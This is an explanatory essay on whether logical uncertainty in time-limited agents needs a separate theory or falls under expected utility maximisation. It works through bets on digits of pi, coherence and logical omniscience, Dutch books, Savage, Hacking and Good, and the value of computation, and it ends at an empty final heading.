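# Is logical uncertainty in time-limited agents a separate problem, or part of maximising expected utility?

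## The 2011 exchange and what "subproblem" can mean

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. Someone who has a correct program for the digits of pi but has not run it has enough information to determine the ten-billionth digit, yet does not know what it is. Researchers in decision theory and artificial intelligence disagree about how much this matters for the theory of rational choice. Some hold that an agent with limited time needs a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, separate from the usual theory of how to learn about the world. Others hold that an agent that serves its goals as well as its limits allow has already dealt with logical uncertainty. There is also a reverse position, that working out the best action is itself a case of reasoning under logical uncertainty.

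### A bet on a far digit of pi

Suppose a bookmaker offers an agent a ticket for four dollars. The ticket pays ten dollars if the ten-billionth decimal digit of pi is odd, and nothing if it is even. The agent has a program that would take an hour to compute the digit, but the offer closes in one minute. This is a *bounded agent*, one with limited time or computing power for each decision. Writers who want to stress time say "temporally bounded". Chance plays no part in the digit, and the agent could find it without any more information about the world if it had time to run the program.

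The usual advice from decision theorists is to choose the action with the highest *expected utility*, the average of the values of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*,

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*),

where U(*o*) is the value of the outcome to the agent and P(*o* | *a*) is the agent's *credence*, the probability it assigns, that *o* will come about if it does *a*. As *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities* recounts, economists have worked with this picture of choice since John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's book of 1947, and in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage made the case that people should behave as though their beliefs were personal probabilities. Let one dollar count as one unit of utility, and let the agent's credence that the digit is odd be one half. Buying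 the ticket gains six dollars or loses four, so its expected utility is ½ × 6 − ½ × 4 = 1. Declining is worth 0, and the agent buys.

The arithmetic is easy, but the probability of one half is a problem. The *Logical Uncertainty* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion forum on rationality and AI, gives one half as the intuitive probability that the googolth digit of pi is odd (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros), even though the rules of logic already settle the question. Standard probability theory doesn't allow that answer because it assumes *logical omniscience*, meaning that the agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, so its credence that the digit is odd has to be 0 or 1.

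Savage himself raised this difficulty with the same example. The philosopher Ian Hacking opened a 1967 paper with Savage's remark that a person betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Savage also asked whether one could improve the theory by "making allowance within it for the cost of thinking", or whether that would entail paradox. The dispute is still over whether the correction belongs inside expected utility theory or in a separate theory. Hacking thought the problem applied to logical consequence in general, not just to pi.

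The LessWrong entry also contains an argument that a credence of one half in a false statement leads to absurdity. Call the digit's actual parity P and the other parity Q. Q is false, and in classical logic a contradiction implies anything, so Q implies that the bet pays a billion dollars. Anyone with credence one half in Q should therefore value the bet at half a billion. The argument depends on switching between two descriptions of Q. The agent gives credence one half to "the digit is odd" but credence 0 to "the digit has the parity that it does not have", and it can reach the billion without first doing the hour's computation only under the second description. The argument still shows that the agent has to be able to suppose that the digit is odd, and reason sensibly from there, without knowing whether it is supposing something impossible.

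Around March 1999 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory, posted a puzzle to a mailing list. You wake up in a universe of twenty people. Ten of them hold the numbers 0 to 9, one each. The other ten all hold the same number, which is the digit of pi at position 100! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 100). You see your own number and must guess that digit. Dai's intuition was that you should guess your own number, and he asked whether this could be derived from principles of reasoning under computational limits, perhaps extensions of probability theory. Ross F., in *Re: reasoning under computational limitations*, replied that it was a simple probability, about 55 per cent.

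The figure is right. If the digit is 7, eleven of the twenty people hold a 7; if it is anything else, one person does. Start with a credence of one tenth in each digit, find a 7 in your hand, and Bayes' rule gives

(1/10 × 11/20) ÷ (1/10 × 11/20 + 9/10 × 1/20) = 11/20.

So the answer doesn't seem to require any extension of probability theory. But Dai was asking about two of the inputs. The first is the probability of one tenth, which nobody derived from anything. The second is the set of ten suppositions about the digit, nine of which describe a universe where pi has a different value. Ross F. could do the calculation because he was willing to treat pi's digit like a ball in an urn, and Dai wanted to know what justifies that.

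### The exchange

Twelve years later the same disagreement came up over a research agenda. Eliezer Yudkowsky was a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). At the institute's 2011 Singularity Summit, he gave a talk called "Open Problems in Friendly Artificial Intelligence", "friendly" being his word for an AI whose goals are good for people. The accompanying list of problems included a theory of logical uncertainty in temporally bounded agents. It also included extending Solomonoff induction to cover higher-order logic and anthropic reasoning (reasoning from the fact that one exists as an observer). Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and favours the shorter ones. Yudkowsky also wanted a way to derive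 a utility function from a realistic model of how people make decisions.

Logical uncertainty was a side topic in the talk. According to the forum post *AI reflection problem*, the talk dealt largely with how an AI could rewrite itself based on proofs about its own proofs. Ideally, such an AI could rely on the principle that whatever it can prove is true. Löb's theorem is an obstacle because adding that principle, in full generality, to a formal system such as ordinary arithmetic would let the system prove every statement, including contradictions. One hope was that an AI might avoid this problem if it held credences in mathematical statements instead of only proving or refuting them. By one listener's account, Yudkowsky said in the question session that he and a colleague had investigated that specific approach and had not found out how it would work.

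Then came the objection. In an online discussion of the Summit's talks, a commenter took up the item on anthropic reasoning and wrote that it lacked a rationale. Intelligent agents, as far as the commenter knew, just maximise some measure of utility, and they deal with anthropic questions automatically in doing so. Much the same went for the theory of logical uncertainty, which was "a sub-problem of solving the maximisation problem". The commenter granted that breaking a problem into sub-problems is valuable, and warned against mistaking one problem for three, or stating a simple problem in a complicated way. (The three are presumably maximisation, anthropics and logical uncertainty.)

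The whole argument is only a few sentences long, but other comments in the same discussion fill in the outlook behind it. One, on the item about human utility functions, pointed out that economists already had a field for this, revealed preference theory. Another compared an item on the list to the choice of a "reference machine", the programming language in which Solomonoff induction measures the length of a hypothesis. It suggested eventually showing the system some real data and letting it design its own, though a hand-made version might help at the start. The common view is that a designer should not solve by hand what a capable system will work out while pursuing its goals.

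Readers of the same talk also drew the opposite conclusion. In the discussion under *AI reflection problem*, two participants disagreed about the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite raises expected utility. One suggested that the machine needed only expected utility, and that the consistency of its new reasoning system did not have to enter the calculation separately. The other replied that the machine averages over possible states of its environment but has no way to average over possible truth values of mathematical statements. Without a proof that the new system is consistent, or an estimate of the probability that it is, there is no expected utility to calculate. On this argument, maximising expected utility depends on handling logical uncertainty first, which is the reverse of the 2011 commenter's view.

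The wording of the item meanwhile changed across the Singularity Institute's lists. Luke Muehlhauser, who had joined the institute in 2011, included the bare question "What is the ideal theory of how to handle logical uncertainty?" in a preliminary catalogue of open problems. He kept the question in his essay "So You Want to Save the World", which was public by 5 January 2012, when the blog post *On AI, Singularity et al* (2012) discussed it. In the essay he added that even an AI will be uncertain about certain logical propositions and long chains of reasoning, and he credited partial solutions to Haim Gaifman, Jon Williamson and Rolf Haenni. Some months later, Muehlhauser's *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"* (2012) sketched a more technical document and named five problems for it. Logical uncertainty was not one of them, but the list ended with "several others", so we can infer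 little from its absence.

A more telling change is that the phrase "temporally bounded agents" had dropped out by the time of Muehlhauser's lists. With that phrase, the item is about how an agent should act when thinking takes time, and a believer in expected utility can reasonably reply that the theory is meant for weighing such trade-offs. The shorter wording reads as a question in logic and probability about the right credence in an unproved statement, and saying that agents just maximise utility does much less to answer it. Some of the later disagreement comes from people answering one wording when their opponents had the other in mind.

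### Three readings of "subproblem"

The commenter's word can mean at least three things, and they differ in what they imply for research.

On the *component* reading, logical uncertainty is a subproblem because any full solution to the maximisation problem must contain a solution to it. This is clearly true of the bet, since the formula for expected utility requires the agent's credence that the digit is odd, and whoever builds an agent that uses the formula must supply one. But this reading doesn't settle whether the problem is open, easy, or worth researching. A component can contain all the difficulty of the larger problem, as a lemma sometimes does in the proof of a theorem.

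The people who drew up the lists accepted the component reading themselves, so anyone who says only that logical uncertainty is part of a larger problem agrees with them. According to the passage in *On AI, Singularity et al*, to give an AI an accurate model of the world, "we need ideal computable theories of priors and of logical uncertainty" (priors are the credences an agent starts from), as well as computable approximations to Bayesian inference. Soares and Fallenstein's *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, a later and fuller statement of the institute's programme, lists logical uncertainty and decision theory under separate headings, both within the larger task of designing highly reliable agents.

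The same passage shows that choosing an action by expected utility runs into logical uncertainty even when the decision isn't about mathematics. Muehlhauser cited a 1990 result by Gregory Cooper that inference in unconstrained Bayesian networks (diagrams of which variables depend on which, with probabilities attached) is NP-hard, and a 1993 result by Paul Dagum and Michael Luby that approximate inference is NP-hard too. Roughly, this means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. An agent could therefore write down all its credences about the weather, its rivals and the market in one network and still lack the time to work out what the network implies about tomorrow. It would be uncertain about its own probabilities in the same way it is uncertain about the digit of pi.

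On the stronger, *by-product* reading, logical uncertainty needs no theory of its own, because an agent that maximises expected utility within its limits will handle it correctly along the way. This is the natural sense of the commenter's "automatically", and the warning about one problem and three makes little sense without it. If this reading is right, a separate research programme is wasted effort. Once someone works out how to build a good bounded maximiser, it will pay sensible prices for tickets on digits of pi without any further theory.

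"Automatically" is ambiguous, though. It may mean that the finished agent has no special part for mathematical statements, just as a good chess program may have no special part for knights. Or it may mean that the designer can build the agent without understanding how it should treat such statements. The commenter needs the second claim, since the lists were of things for people to work out, and the first claim does not establish it. A learning system that has seen the outcome of thousands of bets on parity might settle at a price of five dollars a ticket without anyone supplying a theory. The definition of maximisation does not tell us whether that would generalise to statements unlike any the system has had checked.

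On the final reading, *goal-dependence*, the question of how to handle logical uncertainty is well posed only once the agent's goals are given. For example, buying the four-dollar ticket is the better choice whenever the agent's credence that the digit is odd exceeds 0.4, so credences of 0.45 and 0.9 are equally good for this decision, and time spent deciding between them is wasted. If the price were five dollars, the threshold would be one half, and small errors would start to matter. Goals also determine whether the digit deserves any attention and whether it is worth an hour of computation. On this reading, asking for the ideal credence in an unproved statement is an incomplete question unless a decision is specified.

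The commenter never said that good credences depend on the agent's goals, and "some measure of utility" suggests that any goal would do. Still, goal-dependence is the most interesting thing an advocate of expected utility could mean, and it is independent of the by-product reading. One could think that good credences depend on the stakes and that finding them is a hard problem needing a theory, or that the right credence is the same whatever one wants and a competent maximiser will find it unaided. The obvious reply to goal-dependence is that a real agent seldom knows which bets it will be offered. If the bookmaker may quote any price between nothing and ten dollars, the agent does best with a single figure for the digit that serves at every price. That figure begins to look like an ordinary credence, which the agent could work out before it knew what was on offer.

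## The case for a separate theory

The argument for treating logical uncertainty as a problem of its own runs in four steps.

1. To choose by expected utility, an agent needs credences about the outcomes of its actions. The formula takes these as input.
2. Expected utility theory requires the credences to be coherent, and coherent credences give probability 1 to everything that follows from what the agent is certain of.
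3. No bounded agent can have credences like that.
4. So the theory leaves open which credences a bounded agent should have, and whoever builds the agent must get them from somewhere else.

*Coherent credences* are credences that obey the probability axioms across all logically related statements.

One could object that expected utility theory derives probabilities from preferences instead of taking them as an input. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences among actions satisfy his postulates chooses as though maximising expected utility with some set of probabilities. But this helps little in deciding whether to buy the four-dollar ticket on the ten-billionth digit of pi, because the agent is still trying to work out whether to prefer buying to declining. Savage's postulates also assume logical omniscience, though the economist Barton Lipman later proved a theorem of the same type without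 that assumption.

### From coherence to omniscience

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a version of the probability axioms in which no credence is below 0, every tautology has credence 1, and the credence that one or the other of two incompatible statements is true is the sum of their separate credences.

Let A stand for the axioms of arithmetic and the definition of pi that the agent's program relies on, joined into one long statement. Let X be "the ten-billionth digit of pi is odd", and suppose that the digit is in fact odd, so that A implies X. The agent is certain of A. Then:

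1. P(A) = 1.
2. A cannot be true without X, so "A and X" is equivalent to A.
3. Equivalent statements get equal credence, so P(A and X) = P(A) = 1.
4. If X is true, it is true either together with A or without it. These cases are incompatible, so P(X) = P(A and X) + P(not-A and X), which is at least 1.
5. No credence can exceed 1, so P(X) = 1.

If the digit is even, the same lines give credence 1 to "even" and therefore 0 to "odd". The agent must value the ticket at ten dollars or at nothing, and a credence of one half is wrong in either case.

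The assumption of omniscience comes from the rule that equivalent statements get equal credence. The rule is reasonable when the agent can see the equivalence, as it can with "the digit is odd" and "the digit is not even", but it also applies when the agent can't. Finding out that A is equivalent to "A and X" takes an hour of computing, because it amounts to finding out that the digit is odd. If the rule covered only equivalences the agent had already shown, the derivation could not get past line 3 until the program finished.

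How much the agent has to know also depends on which version of the axiom about tautologies is used. The basic version covers only truths of propositional logic, which are true because of the way they combine "and", "or" and "not". It requires the agent to be certain that the digit is either odd or not odd, but doesn't require any particular credence in either. A stronger version covers all logical truths, including "If A, then X", and line 3 follows. The strongest covers all necessary truths. If the truths of mathematics are necessary, the agent must then be certain of the digit even if it has no opinion about A. The basic version avoids omniscience but has a serious drawback, because an agent could be certain of the axioms of arithmetic and still give credence one half to 2 + 2 = 4.

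Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, give a quicker derivation. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is a 7, and since a statement is never more probable than what it implies, a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The same demand enters here through the word "implies", because the implication holds if the digit is a 7, even if nobody has found that out.

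### Why no bounded agent can comply

An agent that has only a minute can have coherent credences about a single digit by luck. An agent that is certain, for no reason, that the digit is odd will pay up to ten dollars for the ticket, and if the digit is odd, its credences about the digit are coherent. A more cautious agent with a credence of one half is incoherent whatever the digit is. Hardly anyone would call the lucky agent more rational, so coherence is a poor standard for judging agents in this position.

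An agent running on a computer can't be coherent about all of arithmetic, even by luck, and however long it thinks about each question. A coherent agent that was certain of the axioms would give credence 1 to every provable statement and credence 0 to every refutable one. Its credences would therefore separate the provable statements from the refutable ones, and logicians building on Gödel's work have shown that no program can do this correctly in every case.

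A real agent holds credences in only finitely many statements, but checking even these for coherence can be hard. *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, a post on LessWrong, introduces the usual argument for coherence, which is that incoherent credences leave an agent open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that together lose it money whatever happens. One reader asked whether there was a fast way to check a finite table of credences for this weakness, and another replied that the problem is NP-hard and sketched why. Suppose an agent sells tickets on *n* statements, each of which joins three simple claims or their negations with "and". Each ticket costs one dollar and pays *n* + 1 dollars if its statement is true. Someone who buys all the tickets spends *n* dollars, and is sure of a profit exactly when at least one of the statements will be true however the facts turn out. Deciding whether this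 is so is a standard hard problem in computer science, and it involves no arithmetic.

This result proves less than it seems to, because checking whether a table of credences is coherent can be harder than filling in a coherent one. An agent could pick an arbitrary truth value for every simple claim, then give credence 1 to whatever those choices make true and 0 to everything else. Its credences would be coherent by the rules of propositional logic and quick to compute, but absurd, since it would be certain about next year's weather. The agent can't always check whether credences it has formed for good reasons are coherent. Even the arbitrary method fails in arithmetic, because the agent can't choose the digits of pi.

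The natural response is that a bounded agent should come as close to coherence as it can. But how would it tell what is close? Suppose we penalise an agent by the square of the distance between the credence *r* that it adopts and the coherent value, which is 1 if the digit is odd and 0 if it is even. An agent that thinks "odd" has probability *q* expects a penalty of

*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*²,

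which is smallest when *r* = *q*. The advice to approximate the ideal gives the agent back the number it started with, and if it had no number, it still has none.

### A three-way dilemma and its missing premise

In a 2011 forum thread about whether a Bayesian can be uncertain about mathematics, one participant proposed that any credence function either has no value for some statements, rates some conjunction as more probable than one of its parts (P(X) < P(X and Y)), or is certain of everything provable. Each option has a problem. An agent with no credence about the digit can't evaluate the ticket, rating a conjunction above its part is a well-known fallacy, and certainty about everything provable brings back the problem of omniscience.

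The claim is false as it stands. An agent could give credence one half to every statement. It would then never rate a conjunction above one of its parts, because it rates all statements the same, but it would not be certain of any statement, even a provable one.

So the argument needs another premise, which other comments in the thread suggest. Take a provable statement X, and let Y be a full proof of X, with all its lines joined by "and". Each line is a simple step that the agent can check. The premise is that the agent gives credence 1 to every correct proof written this way, together with its last line, which is X. Then P(X and Y) = 1. This gives the three-way choice, because the agent must have no credence for X, give X credence 1, or rate "X and Y" above X. The agent with a constant credence of one half avoids the choice only because it gives one half even to a proof it has checked.

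An agent that assigns probability one half to each of the ten possible values of a digit of pi will pay five dollars for a ticket that pays ten dollars if the digit is 0, and the same for a ticket on each of the other nine values. It spends fifty dollars on the ten tickets and gets ten back, so a bookmaker can profit from it without knowing anything about pi.

The premise requires certainty about proofs, which is less demanding than certainty about theorems because checking a proof is mechanical and usually far quicker than finding one. But "every correct proof" includes proofs too long for the agent to read, such as a full record of the hour's computation of the digit, which an agent with a minute to spare can't check. A bounded agent can therefore reject the premise for long proofs and keep its credence of one half about the digit.

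Another participant suggested avoiding the problem by denying that even simple steps deserve credence 1. This only partly works. If the agent doubts each step by at most ε, and its doubts add up as the axioms require, its credence in a proof of *n* steps is at least 1 − *n*ε. With a doubt of one in a million per step, its credence in a proof of a thousand steps is at least 0.999. It must be at least that sure of the theorem, or it would rate a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts. For a proof of a billion steps, the bound is below zero and so doesn't constrain the agent's credence. Small doubts therefore allow uncertainty about far digits of pi, but not about a theorem with a short proof that nobody has found, where uncertainty is just as natural.

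One reply in the thread accepted the conjunction fallacy, but only across successive answers. An agent that has given its credence in X may then give a higher one for "X and Y", because the mention of Y prompts a useful thought. If asked about X again, it gives a figure at least as high as the one for "X and Y", so it never rates the conjunction above X at any one moment. The effect depends heavily on which thoughts the agent is prompted to have. Another comment pointed out that joining the simple steps of all proofs up to some enormous length in random order would produce a statement that implies everything Y does but is no use to anyone trying to prove X. On this picture, a credence depends on what the agent has worked out so far as well as on what its information implies.

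### Savage, Hacking and Good

The forum participants had returned to a problem that statisticians and philosophers had described decades earlier. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), the source of the remark about a remote digit of pi, Savage traced the problem to his postulates, which require people to act on all the logical implications of what they know. He suspected that any attempt to account within the theory for the time and effort that thinking takes would lead to paradox, though he couldn't prove it. He also left open the possibility that the theory was sound and people needed a clearer account of how to use it.

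Hacking's reply to Savage, *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, proposed a modest repair. A person can know one thing and know that it implies another, yet not know the second because they have never drawn the inference. Hacking therefore replaced logical possibility with "personal possibility". Roughly, a statement is possible for you if you do not know that it is false. Before the program has run, "the digit is odd" and "the digit is even" are both possible for the agent, and the derivation of omniscience fails because it relies on an equivalence the agent hasn't found.

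The repair permits a credence of one half, but it also permits 0.99. Both are consistent with everything the agent has worked out, as long as its credences in "odd" and "even" add up to 1, and an agent with a credence of 0.99 will pay $9.90 for the ticket. Garrabrant and colleagues make this complaint about all proposals that don't apply the rule to an implication until someone has proved it. Such proposals don't settle what the credence should be before then, which is when a bounded agent needs it. The repair therefore answers the objection that probability theory requires the impossible, but it doesn't refute the argument for a separate theory.

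Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem further back, to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), Good proposed a weaker form of coherence that a limited reasoner could satisfy. He later wrote about credences that change through thinking alone, which he called "evolving" and then "dynamic" probabilities. In chess, one of his examples, a player can see everything that determines who can force a win, but their estimate of the chances still shifts as they work through lines of play.

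Good's point raises a further problem, about how the agent should revise its credences. Under the usual Bayesian rule, an agent that learns some evidence E sets its new credence in X to its old credence in X given E. Suppose the agent spends its minute on a calculation that slightly favours "odd". The result already followed from what the agent knew, so a coherent agent would already have been certain of it, and conditioning on it would change nothing. Unless the result of a calculation can count as evidence like any other, the theory lacks a rule for revising credences by thought, as well as a way of setting them in the first place.

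### An ideal for deduction

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses chess to argue that a gap in the theory should matter even to someone who wants a working agent. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which was to lay out the tree of all possible continuations and work backwards from the ends. No computer can build the whole tree, but until programmers had the idea, they would have found it hard to justify confidence in any practical method, because they could not have explained what it was meant to approximate.

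In their view, probability theory does the same for learning about the world. Someone who understands ideal Bayesian inference can ask a capable machine to find better approximations to it. Someone without that understanding would have to ask for something like "find good ways to revise how confident you are", and would have trouble telling whether the machine had done what they wanted. Soares and Fallenstein think it is risky to delegate a crucial task with so little understanding of it. This is their answer to the idea that a good enough system will work out how to handle logical uncertainty for itself.

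Proponents of a separate theory argue that probability theory has no counterpart for uncertainty about deduction. Suppose a box holds a complicated contraption, and a ball dropped in at the top comes out of one of two chutes. Probability theory can represent doubt about which contraption is in the box, but not the uncertainty of someone who has the complete plans and still can't tell where the ball will come out. A time-limited agent is in that position whenever it considers the consequences of a plan or the effects of running software, so the problem extends well beyond bets on the digits of pi.

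Soares and Fallenstein divide the missing theory into two questions. The first is which impossible possibilities an agent should take seriously. They suggest allowing any assignment of truth values that looks consistent so far, and discarding it as soon as a contradiction appears. In the bet on pi, the agent would treat both parities as possible until the program had finished. The second question is how much credence each possibility should have at the start. Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined an attractive set of starting credences in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved the same year that no program could even approximate it. Demski and Paul Christiano had each proposed alternatives, but in 2014 Soares and Fallenstein found neither fully satisfactory, and thought it unclear which properties one should want or which were possible together.

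The comparison with chess also has a weakness. Shannon's tree is an ideal for a player with unlimited time, and an agent with unlimited time could find the digit of pi by running the program. A credence of one half about the digit is more like the score a chess program gives a position it has no time to search. The tree defines what the score estimates but doesn't determine the score, and programmers found good scores largely by judgement and trial. The history of chess therefore supports having an ideal more than it supports the claim that estimates made under time pressure need their own theory.

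Soares and Fallenstein concede that in many fields application came before theory. They argue that theory should come first for a system whose mistakes could kill people, because testing is not enough and designers need to understand beforehand why the system will behave well. Someone who thinks that testing can provide enough assurance, or that the stakes are lower, has less reason to want the theory first.

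### Giving up coherence

Logical omniscience follows from coherence, so an agent could avoid it by being incoherent. A reviewer raised this objection in 2016, when the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess recent papers from MIRI. Nate Soares had written in a blog post that the axioms of probability force a credence of 0 or 1 on any statement that one could deduce in principle. The reviewer pointed out that this holds only for coherent distributions, and that one of MIRI's papers seemed to cite work that did without coherence.

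Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, accepted the correction. He wrote that one can certainly set up a probability distribution with variables named "φ" and "not φ" and leave them completely uncorrelated. But the names are only labels, and such a distribution doesn't help in reasoning about logical claims. Coherence must be weakened because it implies omniscience, and the open question is how to weaken it so that the result is still useful for tasks such as predicting a program's output.

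The bet on pi shows why the choice matters. Suppose that the agent gives credence 0.7 to "odd" and 0.7 to "even". A bookmaker can sell it a ticket on each answer for seven dollars. Each ticket pays ten dollars if it wins, and exactly one will, so the agent is certain to lose four dollars. An agent with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 is also incoherent in the strict sense, but only a bookmaker who has run the program can be sure of profiting from it. The traditional definition of a Dutch book doesn't distinguish these cases because, as Garrabrant and colleagues note, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, the bookmaker only has to know a logical fact that the agent doesn't. Faulting the second agent for this resembles faulting someone for giving even odds on a coin toss because a clairvoyant could have foreseen tails. A useful standard for bounded agents must also limit what the bookmaker can work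 out.

Credences of 0.99 in "odd" and 0.01 in "even" add up to 1, so the problem with them shows only over many bets. An agent that held them for every distant digit of pi would sell ten-dollar tickets on "even" for ten cents each and, if the digits continued to behave as they have so far, would have to pay out on about half of them. A good standard therefore has to make the agent respect the logical relations it has noticed and also learn from the frequencies it has observed. Soares reports that MIRI's researchers had a simple brute-force method for each. One kept credences in statements known to exclude each other from adding up to more than 1. The other learned from the known digits of pi to treat a distant digit as equally likely to be a 3 or a 5. To the researchers' surprise, the two methods appeared incompatible. Further attempts to combine their advantages led to the logical inductor,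 a process whose credences no efficient betting strategy can exploit without limit.

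## The case that maximising expected utility already covers it

The 2011 commenter wrote that agents deal with such questions automatically by maximising utility, but did not explain how. Statisticians and AI researchers had worked out an explanation long before. Its central idea is that thinking is an action that takes time and sometimes leads to better choices. An agent should therefore decide whether to think about a bet first, and for how long, by the same rule it uses to decide whether to accept the bet.

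### Thinking as an action

This view is commonly misunderstood as requiring an agent to calculate the expected utility of everything it might do. An agent that had to do this would never act. In *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, Ortega (2010) estimated the work involved for a very simple system, which runs for one minute and each second takes one of two actions and receives one of two observations. Finding the best plan takes about 4.4 × 10³⁵ elementary operations, because the plan has to include an action for every possible history, and the number of possible histories quadruples every second.

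The rule of maximising expected utility specifies which act to choose, but does not require the agent to find that act by calculating. *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of a course text on decision theory, illustrates this with someone trying to catch a ball. Calculating the ball's path is very hard, but a person who moves so as to keep the angle to the ball within a certain range will end up where it lands. Habits and settled plans can work the same way. If they reliably lead to good acts and take little effort, then by expected utility theory the agent should use them.

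Whether to calculate is then one more choice. I. J. Good, who wrote about credences that change through thinking alone, included this choice in decision theory. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) traces the idea to a 1952 paper in which Good distinguished two kinds of rationality. Type I rationality follows the axioms of decision theory however much time and effort the thinking takes, while type II rationality takes that time and effort into account. Good had therefore already proposed that the theory allow for the demands of thinking when Savage asked in 1967 whether it could. In 1968 Good applied the idea to chess programs, which have to decide how far to search before they move.

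Eric Horvitz, then at Stanford, developed the proposal for computer systems that give advice under time pressure, such as programs for medical diagnosis. In 1987 Horvitz, in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, divided the value of a computation into two parts. One is the improvement in the decision itself. The other is the cost of reaching it, which includes delay and may also include a doctor's difficulty in following the machine's reasoning. The *value of computation* is the expected gain in decision quality from a piece of thinking, less its cost:

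value of computation = E[max EU(*a* | result)] − max EU(*a*) − cost.

In the first term, the agent considers each result the computation might have, finds the expected utility of the best act *a* given that result, and averages over the results. The second term is the expected utility of the best act it could choose now. If the first term exceeds the second by more than the utility lost by computing, the agent should compute before it acts.

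Suppose that the bookmaker offers a new bet on the ten-billionth digit of pi. The agent wins ten dollars if the digit is even and loses eight if it is odd. This time the offer stays open long enough for the agent to run its program, but waiting costs it something. With a credence of one half in each answer, betting at once is worth

½ × 10 − ½ × 8 = 1.

If the agent computes the digit first, it will bet when the digit is even and decline when it is odd. Before the cost of computing, that is worth

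½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

The computation therefore improves the decision by 4, entirely by letting the agent avoid the losing bet. If running the program costs 2, computing first is worth 3 in total, and the agent should do it. If running the program costs 5, computing first is worth 0, and the agent should bet at once without knowing the digit. If the stakes were a hundred times higher, the same computation would be worth running at any cost below 400.

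The formula also covers thinking that doesn't settle the question. If *p* is the agent's credence that the digit is even, the bet is worth 10*p* − 8(1 − *p*) = 18*p* − 8, so the agent should accept whenever *p* is above 4/9. Suppose a quick calculation will move the credence to either 0.55 or 0.45, with equal probability. Both are above 4/9, so the agent would accept the bet either way, and the calculation is worth nothing. A calculation that moved the credence to 0.6 or 0.4 instead would be worth something, because the agent would decline the bet at 0.4. The expected value would then be ½ × 2.8 + ½ × 0 = 1.4, which is 0.4 more than betting at once.

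The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this reasoning into a general method for controlling a program through *metareasoning*, which is reasoning about which computations to carry out and when to stop. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), a summary of part of their book, says that a computation is not worth doing if it would take more time than the gain justifies or if it cannot make a difference. *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2002) describes how the method works. The agent always has a default action, which it would take if it stopped thinking now. At each step it compares that action with the computations it could carry out instead.

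Such an agent can stop too early if it values each computation as if it had to act immediately afterwards. Suppose two weak hints are available, and each moves the credence up or down by 0.05. Neither is worth anything alone, as the example of 0.55 and 0.45 showed. Together they leave the credence at 0.6 a quarter of the time, 0.5 half the time and 0.4 a quarter of the time. The average value is ¼ × 2.8 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 1.2, a gain of 0.2. An agent that looks only one step ahead would never collect the first hint, but an agent that looks further ahead has more to calculate before it starts.

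### Why computing seems to be worth nothing

These calculations all start from a credence of one half that the digit is even, but a coherent agent's credence must be 0 or 1.

With those figures in the formula, if the digit is even, the agent is certain of it and values the bet at 10 both before and after running the program. If the digit is odd, it declines the bet in either case and gets 0. The first two terms of the formula are therefore always equal, which leaves only the cost, so a coherent agent would never run a computation that had any cost. This is the main objection to treating the value of computation as part of ordinary expected utility theory. For computation to have a positive value, the agent needs a probability strictly between 0 and 1 that the digit is even, which the theory doesn't supply and, taken strictly, forbids.

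*Bounded Rationality* gives an example that shows how far the strict theory is from real choice. Someone offers you a hundred pounds for the prime factors of 82,717 and gives you ten seconds. Saying "181 and 457" would win the money, so an expected utility maximiser with coherent credences who wanted the money would say it. Ideal players would find chess equally easy. In 1913 Ernst Zermelo proved that either one side has a strategy that guarantees a win or both sides can force a draw. Two ideal Bayesians who cared only about winning would know which was true, so before the first move either one would resign or they would agree to a draw.

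The distinction between choosing the best act and calculating it doesn't help much here. The person catching the ball has a quick method that leads to the right place, but an agent with a minute to spare has no such method for finding a distant digit of pi. It therefore can't find the best act, even though the rule still defines one.

The same difficulty appears in an exercise from the same chapter, where an agent can turn left, turn right, or stop to compute the expected utility of each and then take the better one. According to the chapter, the third option is generally worse than one of the others, because it ends in a left or right turn anyway and the computing uses resources. This is correct if expected utilities already reflect everything that follows from the agent's information, because the computation then adds nothing to what the agent's credences and values already imply. Stopping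 to compute can be worthwhile only if the agent is uncertain about its own expected utilities, which is a form of logical uncertainty.

Good's type II rationality therefore differs from the standard theory by more than a penalty for thinking. Adding that penalty to a coherent agent's calculations changes nothing, because such an agent gains nothing by thinking. Getting the earlier result for the bet requires giving up full coherence first, as proponents of a separate theory do. The two sides then disagree about where the probability of one half comes from.

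### Taking the number from experience

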